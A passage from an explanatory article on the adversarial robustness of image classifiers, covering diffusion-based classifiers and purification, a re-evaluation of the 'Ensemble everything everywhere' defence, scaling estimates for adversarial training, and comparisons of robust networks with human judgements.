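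Other interventions related to connectedness have not settled whether it affects robustness. Researchers who removed consistently misclassified images tested the resulting classifiers only against weak attacks, and Sanyal and colleagues' finer labels may have helped by teaching the network better features. A convincing experiment would change the number of pieces while keeping ordinary accuracy the same, then test both versions against strong attacks.

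### Generators as classifiers and filters

A diffusion model can itself act as a classifier. Huang and colleagues describe the general method:

1. Add noise to the image.
2. For each label, use the diffusion model to remove the noise as if the image belonged to that class.
3. Choose the label whose reconstruction is closest to the original image.

*Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) proves an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of diffusion classifiers, which limits how fast their scores can change as the image changes. If one label is well ahead, no small change to the image can put another label in front. This gives each image a certified distance within which no attack can succeed. The paper gets larger certified distances by adapting the classifiers to noisy inputs and combining them with randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies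 of an image and takes the most common label.

These classifiers are robust because their scores change slowly as the image changes, which keeps boundaries away from images where one label scores well above the rest. Their regions are no smaller overall, since the method still gives every possible array one of the available labels. The classifiers are also slow, because the work grows with the number of labels, and ImageNet has 1,000. Huang and colleagues add that certified methods often have lower accuracy under attack than adversarially trained networks.

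Purification uses a diffusion model as a filter in front of an ordinary classifier. It adds noise to mask the attacker's change, removes the noise to bring the image back towards the data manifold, and passes the result to the classifier. But the filter and classifier together form a new classifier with its own boundaries, and an attacker can target the combination.

This combination is hard to test because its output is random and its full gradient takes a lot of computation. Early tests therefore used attacks that were too weak. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes two later evaluations that found lower robustness than originally reported, including one with a robust accuracy of 45.83%.

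*NADD* (2026) reports better results on CIFAR-10 than earlier purification methods. Its defence also does better than adversarial training against AutoAttack, but worse against projected gradient descent with gradients averaged over the defence's randomness. A classifier is only as robust as its result against the strongest attack, so the AutoAttack result alone does not show that purification is more robust than adversarial training.

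A related approach trains a simple classifier on a diffusion model's internal features. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) reports that this gives good robustness without adversarial training. Huang and colleagues found that robust accuracy dropped substantially when the attack accounted for randomness. Without randomness, such features withstood small changes better than an ordinary network's, but they still needed adversarial training to be competitive.

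### An ensemble that looked robust

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, tried to make a classifier's perception more like a person's. Human eyes constantly make small movements and see most of a scene at low resolution. Their method imitates this and then combines several predictions:

1. Make copies of the image at 32×32, 16×16, 8×8 and 4×4 pixels, add noise and small random shifts, and feed all four to the network together.
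2. Train a simple classifier on each of the network's intermediate layers. An attack on the final layer often leaves the earlier layers' predictions intact.
3. Combine these predictions with a rule called CrossMax. It subtracts each predictor's highest score from all its scores, then subtracts the highest remaining score for each label, and finally takes a middle or third-highest score per label. This prevents one fooled predictor from deciding the result.

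Without adversarial training, the best version reached 71.88% accuracy against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 48.16% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 figure came from only 128 images, so its standard error is about 4 points. Attacks on the classifier produced recognisable features of the target class instead of noise. Fort and Lakshminarayanan hypothesised that a model will be robust if attacks on it usually look meaningful to people.

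In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first checked whether the original attack was strong enough. They altered the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, but the attack found one for only 60% of the images. Randomness made the gradient unreliable, and CrossMax obscured much of the remaining information about how to change the image.

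They then trained the defence with its published code and built a stronger attack in stages. The third row uses projected gradient descent, and the fourth to sixth rows each add to the attack in the row before. The last row also counts successes from a second attack. All results are for 100 test images and changes of up to 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
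| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack a copy that averages predictions instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Average the gradient over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Use more steps and a different error measure | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Include a second attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Zhang and colleagues did not test the larger and adversarially trained versions because the code and weights for them were not public. Adversarial training had raised the reported figures to 78.13% and 51.28%, but these also came from AutoAttack and may be overestimates. Attacks can contain errors too. Fort discovered a bug in an earlier version of Zhang and colleagues' evaluation that allowed changes ten times too large.

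The result is evidence against the hypothesis that meaningful-looking attacks imply robustness. It may also be evidence against the idea that robustness comes from smaller regions. Fort and colleagues had found that averaging several networks lowers the dimension of their high-confidence regions. This classifier combines many predictors and produces recognisable images, so its regions may also have a low dimension. If they do, low dimension is not enough for robustness.

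Salvatore and colleagues did not test this case because they avoided networks that hide their gradients, which take a lot of computation to sample. They argue that different training could lower the dimension of a network's regions, but none of their 18 networks was trained for that purpose, so their correlation does not test whether such training would make a network robust.

### When the permitted change alters the image's class

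Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how far adversarial training could go with more resources. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images and fitted formulas to the results. For perfectly realistic generated images, one formula for the network's error is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving E, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90% on CIFAR-10.

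Reaching human performance would take about 10^30 operations by this estimate, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024. Their best network used a little over 10^21 operations. The estimate extrapolates across nine orders of magnitude, so it is very uncertain, and it assumes that training methods and network designs stay much the same.

To find out why accuracy might level off below 100%, the researchers examined the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, typically because the attack had created a visible object of another class. The other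 invalid images showed no clear object.

Some changes to these images within the usual limit of 8/255 lead people to put them in another class or in none. A classifier that kept the original label for every permitted change would therefore be wrong by human standards, as Tramèr and colleagues had shown for handwritten digits. Their ImageNet examples needed much larger changes, but CIFAR-10 pictures are small and blurry, so a smaller change can make a deer look like a horse.

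The number 727 is only a rough guide. The people sometimes mislabelled the unmodified pictures too, and their accuracy was about a quarter lower on the attacked versions. The attack was also designed to fool the network, so one designed to fool people might make more images invalid.

Invalid images may make perfect robust accuracy impossible on this test, but they do not explain why the network scores lower than people. On all 10,000 images, the network scored 73.71% and people an estimated 90.46%. Without the invalid images, the scores were 79.49% and 96.46%, so the gap stayed at about 17 points.

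### Robust networks away from photographs

Robust accuracy measures labels only within a small distance of photographs. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, compared networks with people on images further away. They used four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers with robust accuracies from 42.2% to 62.3%, and created images as follows:

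1. Choose two of the classifiers and assign each a different label, such as "lion" and "race car".
2. Search the inputs of an image generator for a picture that each classifier confidently gives its assigned label.
3. Show the picture to ten people and ask which of the two labels fits better.

The experiment used 1,008 images and 60 people. Each classifier predicted 48.6% to 51.3% of individual answers correctly on the images designed around it, where guessing would give 50%. The majority answer of other people predicted them correctly 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

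The classifiers' average had to be close to 50%, because the two classifiers always disagree about an image and exactly one of them matches the label a person chooses. The result does show that none of the four was consistently closer to people than the others, and that people largely agreed about images on which robust networks gave confident, conflicting answers.

A fairer comparison used 17 other robust networks that played no part in making the images. They matched people's answers 67.3% of the time on average, while people matched one another 81.3% of the time. These images are still unusually difficult, because the search selected ones on which robust networks disagreed. Even so, the results show that adversarial training can move boundaries away from photographs without putting them where people would in the rest of image space.
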